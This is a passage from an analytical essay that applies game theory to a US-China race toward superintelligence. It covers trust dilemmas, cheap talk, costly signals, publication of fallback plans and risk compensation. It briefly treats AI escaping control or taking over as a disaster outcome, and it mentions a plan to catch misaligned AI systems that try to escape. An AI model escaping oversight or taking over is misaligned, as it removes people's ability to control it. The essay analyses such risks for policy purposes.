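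- A nuclear power that expects to be helpless if its rival wins has a strong motive to attack the rival's data centres first.
- An AI that could defeat a superpower's army would be catastrophic to lose control of. It would probably also have to improve very fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it.
- Whoever controlled such a system could use it against their own country's democracy.

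Katzke and Futerman conclude that states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9. Verification could therefore be far from perfect. With these payoffs, even if a plan cut American confidence in Chinese restraint from 90% to 20%, the United States would still do better by holding back.

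However, another of their examples gives a very different threshold. In it, the US is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead, and it regards a Chinese victory as no better than losing control, so it goes ahead. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% sure that China would too, and a modest loss of confidence could change its decision. The thresholds differ because valuing mutual restraint at 10 makes racing look much worse by comparison than a 10% risk of losing control does. Katzke and Futerman don't take a position on how likely loss of control is, so their assumptions can't settle which threshold is closer to the truth.

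The opposing view is that the winner takes everything, so no state can risk waiting. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down for safety becomes less secure if its rival continues, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. The paper argues that defeat is an immediate risk while misalignment is a future one. But its formula leaves out the danger from AI, which makes this result almost inevitable. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, also treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, and treats the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, but this is a choice about how to classify the scenarios and isn't evidence of what governments want.

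The size of the prize and the cost of losing have different effects, which talk of "winner takes all" tends to obscure. If holding back alone in the first table meant permanent subjection to the rival, worth −6 instead of 0, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would have to be 8/9 sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A higher cost of losing therefore raises the confidence a state needs, but its beliefs about the rival still matter. They stop mattering only when the prize is so large that the state expects to do better by racing alone than under mutual restraint.

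*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, allows for both games. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between a normal pace of development and a faster, riskier one. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the second gets B. If either country speeds up, both lose c, which covers disasters such as a war or losing control of the system. If only one speeds up, the other still builds AGI first with probability x, which is below one half.

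Speeding up against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected advantage of (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this advantage is more than the cost c, and a stag hunt if it is less. If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the advantage is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so a cost of 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 3 gives a stag hunt.

In the stag hunt, their payoffs also imply that a country should hold back if its confidence p is greater than the advantage divided by the cost. With an advantage of 2 and a cost of 3, as in the first table, this threshold is 2/3. If the cost rises to 10, it falls to 1/5.

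Repetition complicates this because, as Jervis pointed out, a prisoner's dilemma that continues indefinitely can be more like a stag hunt. Each side may hold back now to keep the other's cooperation later. In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, AGI may arrive in any round. If it is unlikely to arrive soon, and the countries do better in the meantime when both are careful, they can sustain restraint by each threatening to race permanently if the other cheats. But AGI's arrival ends the game, so the threat weakens as AGI gets closer. Beliefs about a rival's restraint could therefore matter a great deal early on but much less just before AGI arrives.

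These games also show why unconditional restraint is fragile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a set of strategies in which always developing safely is never an equilibrium, because a rival can take one unsafe step, play safe from then on, and win by half a step. When the danger to the winner is high, the only equilibrium is to start safely and then copy the other player. A player who does this against a reckless rival stays slightly behind and lets the rival take the final risk. This protects the player only if the danger falls on the winner alone, but most people who worry about superintelligence fear that it would endanger others too.

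### How dangerous must each side think AI is?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, compares three cases. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it, that side either wins safely or causes a disaster for everyone. If both build it, each has an even chance of getting there first, and the winner runs the same risk of disaster as a lone builder. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint whenever the expected harm from disaster exceeds the expected benefit of winning.

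How high the chance of disaster must be to make the game a stag hunt depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the chance must be above 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The writer was replying to Hunter Ash, who had argued that a deal would need a chance of disaster well above 50%. That is true only for someone who thinks winning is about as good as disaster is bad.

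How bad it is to lose doesn't affect where the game changes, as the post points out, but it does affect how much a side must trust its rival afterwards. If losing is as bad as winning is good, the post's assumptions imply that a side must be at least this confident that its rival will hold back.

| Chance that racing ends in disaster | Disaster as bad as winning is good | 9 times as bad | 99 times as bad |
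|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Races regardless | Races regardless | 49% |
| 5% | Races regardless | Races regardless | 19% |
| 12% | Races regardless | 81% | 7% |
| 20% | Races regardless | 44% | 4% |
| 45% | Races regardless | 14% | 1% |
| 60% | 67% | 7% | Under 1% |

Expectations about a rival matter most just after the game changes. In the middle column, a government that sees a 12% chance of disaster must be 81% sure that its rival won't race before it will hold back too, so a little bad news could lead it to race. At 45%, Greenblatt's estimate for Plan D, it needs to be only 14% sure, and most bad news would not change its decision. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of disaster would rise from 44% to 62%.

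The post's writer thinks that leaders of the main AI companies already take the danger seriously enough for a deal to be possible. Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more. But a commenter objected that winning could be worth far more than the post supposes, because the winner might shape the whole future according to their own values. The commenter added that building superintelligence quickly might let somebody in power live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. The writer doubted that government leaders think about this but conceded that company executives very well might. An ageing executive who thinks this way could be in the first column while the public is in the third.

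Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*. They assume that two states each choose between racing, with a 15% risk that the winner's AI escapes control, and a pause that removes this risk. They took the 15% from surveys of AI researchers, which gave widely varying estimates. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better it is to win than to lose, how uncertain the technology is, and how much loss of control would harm both states. They set the value of a safe win at 1.

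Roussel and colleagues find four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, the cost is so high that both states pause.
- In Preemption, each fears the other's victory more than disaster, and both race.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to and races if it doesn't.
- In Subversion, the leading state pauses but the one behind it races, hoping to overtake.

Only Trust is a stag hunt, where each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. For two evenly matched states competing for a winner-take-all prize with little technological uncertainty, the formulas place the game in Trust when loss of control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Whatever the states expect of each other, both race below that range and both pause above it. Within the range, the confidence a state needs that its rival will pause before it pauses too falls from 79% when loss of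 control is twice as bad as a safe win is good to 48% when it is three times as bad and 20% when it is five times as bad.

A clear lead narrows the range. If one state would win 70% of the time when both behave alike, the range runs only from about 2.6 to 4.9, and above 79% it disappears. At least one state then has a best choice that doesn't depend on what it expects the other to do. The state behind races regardless if loss of control would not be too harmful, but if the harm would be greater, the leader pauses regardless. Greater uncertainty about the technology also narrows the range, and it makes a pause attractive at a lower level of harm. So the critics' worry about expectations is most plausible when the US and China are close and both are confident that superintelligence can be built.

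An upper limit exists partly because a paused state in this model can still reach superintelligence first, which it does 18% of the time against an equally capable racer. Pausing therefore makes a safe outcome more likely even if the rival races, which would not be true if the state had really stopped. In the RAND model, where one hasty country is enough to expose everyone to the full danger, the required confidence shrinks as the potential harm grows but never reaches zero.

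Restraint depends on what both sides believe, which these models make easy to forget. Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If Washington puts the chance of disaster at 20% and Beijing puts it at 5%, Beijing races regardless, and Washington will race too if it knows this. Restraint is stable only if both put the chance above 10% and each believes that the other does. This is why Abraham and colleagues want the two governments to share information until the danger is common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. Their model assumes that both sides already see the risks in the same way, which is probably the hardest part to achieve.

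Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are moving in the right direction. They cite open letters signed by leading researchers, polls showing public concern, and the safety institutes that several governments have set up since Britain founded its own in November 2023. This evidence is mostly Western, and a government can fund a safety institute while still wanting to win the race. Roussel and colleagues admit in *The Selfish Moratorium*, their plain-language version of the argument from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, that investment and official rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth it. A commenter on that piece disputed that China is racing at all, saying that it mainly wants to spread cheap models through its industry. If so, American talk of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes closer to the false belief Merton described than anything in the safety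 plans does.

If both governments think racing is worth the risk, a pessimistic fallback plan can't discourage them from holding back, because they already don't want to. That changes if the campaign to convince them of the danger succeeds. In the middle column of the table, a government that raises its estimate of the chance of disaster from 5% to 12% goes from racing whatever its rival does to holding back if it is at least 81% confident that its rival will too. Pessimism about the rival then matters, though it matters less again if the government's estimate of the danger keeps rising.

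## Can publishing a plan change what a rival does?

A government that fears superintelligence enough to prefer mutual restraint still has to guess how much its rival fears superintelligence. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a slight doubt about a rival can make an arms race certain if the two sides don't communicate, and that non-binding talk can prevent the race.

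In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. Each knows how large a financial, political and moral burden building would be for itself, but not for its rival. A government that holds back while its rival builds suffers a large loss, and one that builds alone makes a small gain. A government whose burden is smaller than the gain from building alone is a committed racer, which builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Any other government would hold back if it were sure that its rival would too.

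To see how the doubt spreads, suppose the loss is 10, the gain is 0.4, and each government's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8. A government that expects its rival to build with probability q should build if its cost is below 0.4(1 − q) + 10q.

1. Committed racers have a cost below 0.4, so there is a 5% chance that a government builds regardless.
2. With q at 5%, the formula gives 0.88. Governments with costs up to 0.88 therefore build too, which raises the chance to 11%.
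3. With q at 11%, the formula gives 1.46, and the chance rises to 18%.
4. It then goes to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, and in the next round every government builds.

Both governments race even though there is a 90% chance that neither is a committed racer. Making committed racers rarer only adds rounds to the reasoning. This reasoning resembles that in a global game, except that here neither government can infer anything about the other's cost from its own.

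The spiral depends on a wide spread of possible costs. If every government except the committed racers had a cost above 5, nobody would join in at the second step and the chance would stay at 5%. Baliga and Sjöström also point out that the spiral can't start if both sides know one government's true preferences. So a plan that showed a government's reluctance to race could calm its rival, if the rival believed it.

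### Talk between the two governments

Belief is the difficulty with cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. Every government wants its rival to hold back, so every government has a reason to sound peaceful. If the tougher governments simply said "hawk" and the gentler ones said "dove", Baliga and Sjöström prove, they would all race anyway. The arrangement that works is stranger:

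- Governments with high costs say "dove", and hold back if the rival says it too.
- Governments with the lowest costs, including all the committed racers, also say "dove" but then build.
- A group in between says "hawk". Two hawks both hold back, because neither can be a committed racer. If a hawk meets a dove, both build.

The middle group cares most about matching its rival. Saying "hawk" often leads to a race, but it removes the doubt about what the rival will do. It also separates these governments from the doves, leaving a gap in the range of costs where the spiral stops.

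These results come from solving their equations for the example and taking the more peaceful of the possible outcomes. Without talk, both governments race in every row.

| Chance that a government is a committed racer | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Talk greatly reduces the chance of a race, but brings it close to zero only if committed racers are very rare. In the first row, 19% of governments say "dove" and build anyway, almost four times the share of committed racers. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as a real example of this tactic. There is also always an equilibrium in which neither side listens, so talk has no effect.

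### When an outsider speaks

In that model, the two governments make the statements, and each knows its own costs. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) added an outsider who can only make a public statement. The outsider knows how willing country A's leader is to race, and everybody knows what the outsider wants. A hawkish outsider wants A to race and a dovish one wants A to hold back, but both want country B to hold back.

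The statement's effect depends on how each country reacts to the other. Their actions are strategic complements if aggression by one side makes aggression more attractive to the other, as in a stag hunt. They are strategic substitutes if aggression by one side makes aggression less attractive to the other, so that a country tends to back down when its rival gets tougher.

When each country is more inclined to race if it expects the other to, a hawkish outsider can start a conflict by making a public statement. Suppose that the cost of racing lies between 0 and 10 for each country, racing alone brings a gain of 2, and holding back alone brings a loss of 8. Without the hawk, each country races half the time. The hawk speaks only when country A's leader is wavering, which happens about 13% of the time. Country B takes the statement as a sign that A will race, so B races with 80% probability.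 A expects this and races too.

The hawk's silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A's leader is not one of the waverers. All the waverers would have held back without an outsider, so B races 58% of the time even when it hears nothing. Overall, the chance that both race rises from 25% to 42%, and the chance that both hold back falls from 25% to 13%.

A dove has no such power under complements. Everyone knows that the dove would always choose the more calming message, so B learns nothing from it. Under substitutes, the hawk has no effect for the same reason, while a dove can make things worse. Baliga and Sjöström compare the dove's message to a peace rally in country A, which shows B that A is about to back down and so emboldens B. Swapping the gain and loss in the example lowers A's chance of racing from 50% to 32% but raises B's from 50% to 61%, and the chance that both hold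 back barely changes.

It isn't obvious which case fits AI. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) finds that the two sides' actions are complements when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage, and substitutes otherwise. Most people who expect superintelligence think getting there first would be a huge advantage, but a race might kill everyone, so a government frightened enough of both sides racing might slow down when its rival sped up.

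### Does a safety researcher fit the model?

Greenblatt is a poor match for the outsider, mainly because he has no private knowledge of what an American president would do. He bases his 45% forecast for Plan D mostly on public information, so an official in Beijing who read it would learn what one well-informed American expects. Baliga and Sjöström find that an outsider's silence alarms people less when he may know nothing. His statements should also carry less weight if listeners suspect that he is guessing.

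He also favours an agreement, unlike their hawk. If he had cared only about Beijing's reaction, he would not have published discouraging odds. Publishing them suggests he was writing for researchers and meant what he wrote. So a foreign reader might trust his pessimism more than the same words from someone who wants America to race, though it would still be only his opinion.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is a better example because it advises Congress, so a Chinese official could reasonably think it knows something about the mood there. The commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, the researcher Mateusz warns that following this advice could trigger the race the commission claimed to be responding to. He thinks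 Chinese leaders had not committed to seeking a decisive advantage through AI.

Company staff fall somewhere in between, since they may know what their employer intends but not what the White House intends. A rival may not distinguish between the company and the government. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research finding that Chinese military researchers who reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, consistently treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Baliga and Sjöström observe that provocateurs gain power when foreigners can't tell their acts from those of a country's leaders. One of their cases is the naval patrols that parts of the US government sent into the Tonkin Gulf in 1965 to provoke an attack. The North Vietnamese probably couldn't tell whether top US leaders had approved the patrols.

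### What different documents reveal

Rivals learn more from a costly signal, an act that a sender with other intentions would lose too much by imitating. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their own hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish them for not carrying out, or sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which both kinds changed how members of Israel's parliament judged another country's resolve.

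Fearon's examples mostly concern willingness to fight. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, studied how states can show that they are safe to cooperate with. His main result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states will take greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. For example, a government that has signed an AI agreement loses little by letting foreign inspectors into its largest data centre, unless it plans to cheat there, in which case it would lose a great deal. The data centres that each side can destroy in *AI 2040*'s Plan A could work as a similar signal.

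But Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassuring a rival is harder than threatening one. Voters who distrust the rival are unlikely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to it, and gestures of cooperation often leave even an honest state more vulnerable. A state that is gaining power also has trouble proving its intentions through good behavior, because a hostile state would behave well too until it was strong enough to stop.

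Patell and Guest think that powerful AI makes this last problem much worse. If AI might let the United States dominate every other country, even an aggressive American government would spend a fortune beforehand to look restrained, so the spending would prove little. An honest government may also lose power to an aggressive one, or change its mind once domination becomes possible. They see more promise in deposits that a country would forfeit if it broke its word, though these would have to be enormous.

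The table ranks four kinds of document or commitment, from least to most informative about a government's intentions.

| | What it costs | What a rival can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Essay by an outside researcher | The author's time, and some reputation if it turns out wrong | What one informed person expects |
| Company policy | Embarrassment, and perhaps some staff, if the company breaks it | What the company's leaders want others to expect of them |
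| Government strategy | Political trouble if the government reverses it | What the present leaders want, at least officially |
| Funded programme | Money, skilled people and computing power | What the government will pay for, and what it may soon be able to do |

A rival can probably learn more about Anthropic from its six-week delay in training its next model than from any policy document, because the company gives something up by delaying. The rival learns less about Washington. *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their motives may differ from those of their home government.

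A funded programme comes last because it sends a signal and also strengthens the country that funds it. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) makes this point about mobilisation, which costs money whether or not war follows and also improves the chance of winning one. Extra computing power for an American national AI project would similarly be both a signal and a head start. A rival can't easily tell whether such a programme is insurance or a decision to race, though what the money buys may help it judge. A programme to catch misaligned AI systems inside companies, the sort of work Greenblatt's Plan D calls for, gives Beijing much less to fear than a programme to build the systems faster.

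### What if the rival already expects a race?

The strongest objection to this argument is that Chinese officials can already see from American budgets, export controls and speeches that the United States may race, so they learn nothing from one more pessimistic document. This is probably right for most essays. But publication can also change what American officials believe about China, even if Chinese officials learn nothing.

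Suppose an internal American memo argues that a deal will probably fail. Beijing has obtained a copy, but Washington thinks there is only a 25% chance of that. Washington expects Beijing to hold back with 90% probability if it hasn't seen the memo and 30% if it has. Washington's overall estimate of the chance that Beijing holds back is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. This is above the two-thirds Washington needs in the first stag hunt described earlier, so Washington holds back.

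Then somebody publishes the memo. Beijing's view of America hasn't changed, but Washington is now certain that Beijing has seen the memo, so it lowers its estimate of Chinese restraint to 30% and races. Both governments already knew what the memo said, but publication made it common knowledge, which is how a document can do harm without containing any news.

The mechanism works only if both governments notice the document and each realises that the other has noticed. A president's speech easily meets that condition, but a post on a specialist forum almost never does unless a newspaper or a politician takes it up. If both sides already treat the race as common knowledge, publishing a plan reveals little. As Mateusz recounts, a US House committee recommended in 2020 that the country focus on winning "the AI race", and in 2023 Altman told the Senate that regulation might let China go faster.

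Publicity can encourage restraint in the same way. If both governments publicly accepted a report on how to verify a pause, each would know that the other knew cheating was hard to hide. Two classified reports with the same findings would help less, because neither government would know what the other had concluded.

### Publishing or circulating privately

Circulating a plan privately keeps it from becoming common knowledge, but it also gives up outside scrutiny, and the plan may leak, as governments' worst-case plans have before. A leaked plan could do more damage than a published one, because the rival would have more reason to believe a plan that wasn't written for it to read. If a leak did three times as much harm as open publication, secrecy would reduce the expected harm only if the chance of a leak was below one in three.

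A rival may also draw conclusions from secrecy, as B does from the hawk's silence. Nobody will infer much if a small research group publishes no fallback, since it may not have one. But governments do make contingency plans, and a rival that hears nothing about them may assume the worst. Trager finds in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that wars can happen because determined states decline to reveal their intentions, even when doing so would have prevented the war.

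A government could explain its fallback to the rival in private talks. Patell and Guest call private assurances a standard example of cheap talk and doubt they would be enough when so much is at stake. They still see some value in regular contact, because each side can learn whether the other believes it and get warning if intentions change. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, some scholars argue that keeping threats and agreements secret can also reduce the risk of accidental escalation, because it spares leaders a backlash at home.

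CSET lists tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. These tensions vary across the parts of a fallback plan, so its authors can decide separately whether to publish each part. Outside criticism helps a lot with methods for detecting a misaligned AI, and publishing them reveals almost nothing about a government's intentions. Publishing the date on which Washington would give up on talks reveals a great deal about its intentions, and criticism is less useful there.

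### Conditional and unconditional wording

A rival that reads "we will race" can conclude that restraint is pointless, but "we will race if you do, and stop if you stop" gives it a reason to hold back, as long as it believes both halves. Yoder takes this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who argued that the threat "stop or I'll shoot" works only with an implied promise not to shoot someone who stops. If the promise isn't believable, the threat becomes unconditional, and the other side may as well fight.

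In the peaceful equilibrium of Baliga and Sjöström's first model, governments with high costs of building say "dove", then hold back if they hear "dove" and build if they hear "hawk". Reluctant governments that combine restraint with this fallback can avoid a race that would otherwise be certain in the model, which counts against any claim that preparing to race must undermine restraint. But the toughest governments also say "dove", so careful wording doesn't prove good faith.

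The promise to stop is harder to believe than the threat to race. American voters might punish a president who threatened to race and then didn't, but they are less likely to punish one who promised China restraint and then raced. So a government that publishes a conditional fallback should use most of its costly signals to back the promise, for example by paying for inspections before the talks have succeeded. Lifland's proposal does this by having the US pause before negotiating.

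Conditions also have a drawback. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes a tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and learning whether to trust it later. If Washington matches everything Beijing does, even a hostile Beijing has a reason to behave well, so its good behaviour reveals less about what it wants.

Both sides also have to be able to check whether a condition has been met. "If China races" could mean a large training run, a new chip factory or a hostile speech, and an American official who wants to race could find one of these in almost any month. A limit on computing power that inspectors can measure would be harder to interpret so loosely. It would also be easier to include in a short summary, which is all most officials on either side are likely to read.

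## Does a better fallback make racing more attractive or restraint less risky?

A fallback plan can affect a race by changing what each outcome is worth, even if no one's expectations about a rival change. In the first stag hunt earlier, a state gets 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, so it needs to be at least two-thirds confident of its rival's restraint before it holds back. The table changes one of these payoffs at a time, where p is again that confidence.

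| What the fallback changes | Value of holding back | Value of racing | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4p | 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p | 2/3 |
| A race between both sides is safer (2 becomes 3) | 4p | 3p + 3(1 − p) = 3 | 3/4 |
| Holding back alone costs less (0 becomes 1) | 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p | 2 + p | 1/2 |
| Racing alone is less profitable (3 becomes 2) | 4p | 2p + 2(1 − p) = 2 | 1/2 |

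In the original game, a government that is 70% sure its rival will hold back also holds back, because its expected payoff is 2.8 from holding back and 2.7 from racing. If a race between both sides becomes safer, the expected payoff from racing rises to 3, so the government races instead. Each of the other two changes gives it a stronger reason to hold back.

People use the word "fallback" for measures that make a race safer, measures that protect those who hold back, and measures that make racing alone less attractive. A cheap Plan D method for catching AI systems that try to escape makes a race safer if every company adopts it. A government that pauses but keeps its chips and research teams ready to restart is protected if others don't pause. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes another form of protection, a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one technology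 and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If a country can cut off chips to another that cheats, there is less to gain from racing alone.

A quick restart also stops a cheat from keeping its lead for long. If both sides can restart quickly, each loses less by holding back alone and gains less by racing alone. With both changes in the table, the confidence needed falls to 1/3.

Safety methods are harder to classify because they usually work just as well for a country that races alone. If a method adds half a point to both racing alone and a mutual race, racing is worth 2.5 + p, and a country must be 83% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If the method adds a full point to each, the country must be completely certain, and any larger benefit turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The method also makes a racing rival less dangerous to a country that holds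 back, which offsets a little of this effect.

A better fallback can leave both states better off even if it means they need more confidence to hold back. If both were going to race anyway, each gets 3 instead of 2 from the safer race in the table. If they were going to hold back and the fallback leads them to race, each gets 3 instead of 4. With these payoffs, the fallback does harm overall only if it ends restraint more often than it improves a race that would have happened anyway.

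### Can safer technology make a race more dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which the danger always falls when precautions set teams back less. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

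Suppose n teams are racing and none knows any team's skill, including its own. Let s be the chance that the winner avoids disaster, and e be how much more a team values winning safely than having a rival win safely. Winning is then worth es more to a team than losing. A team that cuts its precautions by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, but it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The benefit and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, that is 50%. If µ rises to 1.5, which means that teams gain less by skimping on safety, it falls to 25%.

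But every team in this model has to race, so greater safety can't draw in more teams. According to the formula, if a third team joined when µ is 1.5, the chance of disaster would go back up to 50%, which would cancel the whole improvement.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the winner and the loser alike.

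In one of their examples, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, and one state starts behind the other. What they do depends on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time somebody deploys it:

- Above about 20%, both states wait. If the one behind catches up, they deploy a weaker version with a 5% risk.
- Between about 17% and 20%, the state behind waits, but both deploy their most powerful version if it catches up.
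- Below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful version from the start.

A safety advance that cuts this risk from 21% to 16% therefore raises the overall risk of disaster, because the states give up an option with a 5% risk for one with a 16% risk. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. They give the example of autonomous weapons, which major armies have hesitated to deploy without human supervision because mistakes could kill civilians or escalate a crisis. A partial improvement in safety might lead armies to deploy them unsupervised while the risks are still large.

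Once states are deploying their most powerful version at every stage, however, any further improvement in safety reduces the overall risk. They reach that point sooner when enmity is high, because states that hate losing accept more danger. So safety research is most likely to backfire between moderately hostile rivals who are holding back because they fear the technology. In that situation, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safe.

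In Greenblatt's Plan D, the company carries on despite what he considers a 45% risk of takeover, so a method that lowers the risk can hardly tempt it to start racing. The worry that a better fallback encourages racing applies more to an undecided government, or to companies that have already agreed to pause.

People may also respond to danger less than these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes a laboratory race in which unsafe steps brought players more money and faster progress but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. In this experiment, falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. If governments behave like these players, the benefit of reassuring the side that is behind could outweigh the harm of making racing slightly safer.

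### Two kinds of safety progress

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men, and its model has much the same threshold as RAND's. A company keeps developing whatever its rival does, unless the risk of disaster outweighs the extra profit, in which case it stops only if its rival does.

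Suppose another month of development would raise all of a company's future profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of ruin. The company would stop if its rival did. If a new safety method cuts the risk to 1%, the company would continue even if its rival stopped, which turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Over three years of development, a 1% monthly risk adds up to a 30% chance of ruin, ten times the 3% risk of the single month the company would have been willing to forgo without the new method.

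Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more encouraging result about a different kind of progress: safety research that steadily raises the level of capability companies can safely reach. Each of two companies can pace itself, staying at that level as it rises, or race past it and risk a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because a company that paces itself gives up less growth.

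For example, suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. Suppose also that the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) is 0.45 whenever either company is past the safe level. If the safe level rises half as fast as a racing company's capabilities, pacing can't last unless the hazard is at least 0.5, so the companies race. If it rises 80% as fast, racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard is above 0.4, so they pace themselves. But Fudenberg and Koh also find that lowering the hazard itself favours racing.

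Some safety methods let companies build more capable systems safely, which makes an agreement less of a sacrifice. Others, including most of Plan D's emergency measures, make unsafe development easier to survive, so breaking the agreement becomes less frightening. A lot of alignment research does some of both, which makes it hard to say in advance which effect will be larger.

Another complication is that Alexander's fallback depends on keeping safety-minded companies in the lead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who buy computing power and decide how much to spend on safety. In this model, subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors usually reduces the danger, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more concerned often increases it. Slightly greater concern for safety is therefore a poor reason to help a company race.

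All of these models show which way an effect could go, but give little indication of its size. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a rough comparison. Three companies race from AI that automates the work of machine learning engineers to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing takes them 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers that chance to 53.6%. A common limit on the share of computing power used for capability research would extend the time to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

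On these figures, the safety requirement is much worse than an agreement but still well worth having. For someone who gives the common limit a 30% chance, the safety requirement would do net harm only if it eliminated nearly all of that chance. Gan takes the 75%, an illustrative figure, from the AI Futures Project.

### What a good alternative does to negotiations

Negotiators compare any offer with what they would get without a deal. A government that could do well in a race can therefore demand better terms, but it will also reject some deals it would otherwise have accepted.

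In the stag hunt, mutual restraint is worth 8 points to the two states together, and a race gives them 2 each. Suppose they can divide the 8 points as they like, for example by bargaining over how much computing power each may keep. Each state will accept any share above 2, so Washington's share can be anywhere between 2 and 6. If they split the gain over racing equally, each gets 4.

Suppose Washington finds a fallback that makes a race worth 3 to it, while the race is still worth 2 to Beijing. Washington will no longer sign a deal that gives it less than 3. Splitting the remaining gain equally gives Washington 4.5 and Beijing 3.5. If Beijing then finds an equally good fallback, they are back to 4 each, but the total gain from a deal has fallen from 4 points to 2. If verification reduces the deal's total value by 3 points, a deal that was worth signing before the fallbacks improved no longer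 is.

Governments have sometimes built weapons as bargaining chips for this reason, but the leverage helps only if they are still willing to trade the weapons. A safety programme is an odd bargaining chip, since nobody would want Washington to give it up. It would affect the talks mainly by making Washington more comfortable with the outcome if they failed.

A fallback can also help keep a deal in force. As in the repeated RAND game, the threat of a permanent race can deter cheating. Fudenberg and Koh show that this works only if pacing is always at least as good for both companies as a mutual race. Making that race less bad for the companies weakens the threat.

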